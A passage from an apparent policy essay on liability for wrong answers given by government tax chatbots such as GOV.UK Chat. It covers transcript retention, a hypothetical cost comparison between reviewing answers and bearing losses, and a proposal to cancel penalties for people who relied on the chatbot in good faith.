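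Twelve months is short for a tax dispute, because HMRC normally has four years from the end of the tax year to send a bill, and longer if the taxpayer was careless. If the woman asked her question in June 2026 and cleared the chat the same day, the server copy would disappear in June 2027, but HMRC could still bill her until April 2031. The public can often find an old GOV.UK page in the National Archives' web archive, but the archive doesn't copy conversations in an app.

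The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group advises users to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers. The screenshots need to show the date and the question, because HMRC will want to know whether the user mentioned relevant facts, such as having tenants. ACUS would instead have the agency offer every user a written record with the date and time. Agencies could also keep transcripts for as long as they can reopen a person's tax affairs, but this creates privacy risks, so giving users a signed copy to keep seems better.

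### Putting a price on wrong answers

When the citizen bears the loss, it does not appear in the public body's accounts, which distorts the body's choice between reviewing answers and sending them directly. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gives 100,000 answers at 90% accuracy, so 10,000 are inaccurate. If 2% of those cost someone money, and the average loss is £1,000, 200 people lose a total of £200,000.

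Having agents review every answer for two minutes, at £24 an hour, would cost £80,000. If review prevented half of the losses, it would save citizens £100,000. But a public body that never compensates anyone would spend the £80,000 and save nothing itself. If it had to cover the losses, it would have a reason to pay for the review or to find a cheaper way of preventing the same errors, such as better tests or a warning on questions about gifts of property.

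The main objection to such liability, which the Supreme Court gave in *Richmond*, is that a government that has to pay for its mistakes will give less information and control it more strictly, so everyone who would have received a correct answer loses. GOV.UK Chat, which already refuses some questions about inheritance tax, might refuse many more. Such liability may also seem unfair to other taxpayers. A second woman who gave away a similar flat after getting the right answer would pay her £23,280 in full, and may wonder why the state should cover the same sum for someone who asked a chatbot.

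Both objections are weaker against cancelling penalties and interest. A public body could promise to cancel them for anyone who can show that they gave the relevant facts and followed the chatbot's answer in good faith. Nobody would escape tax that others pay, and the cost would be modest enough that officials would have little reason to stop answering. The woman with the flat might not qualify, because she never mentioned the tenants. The promise would help people like her only if it also covered facts the chatbot should have asked about. She would then save £3,492 and the interest, but still owe £23,280.
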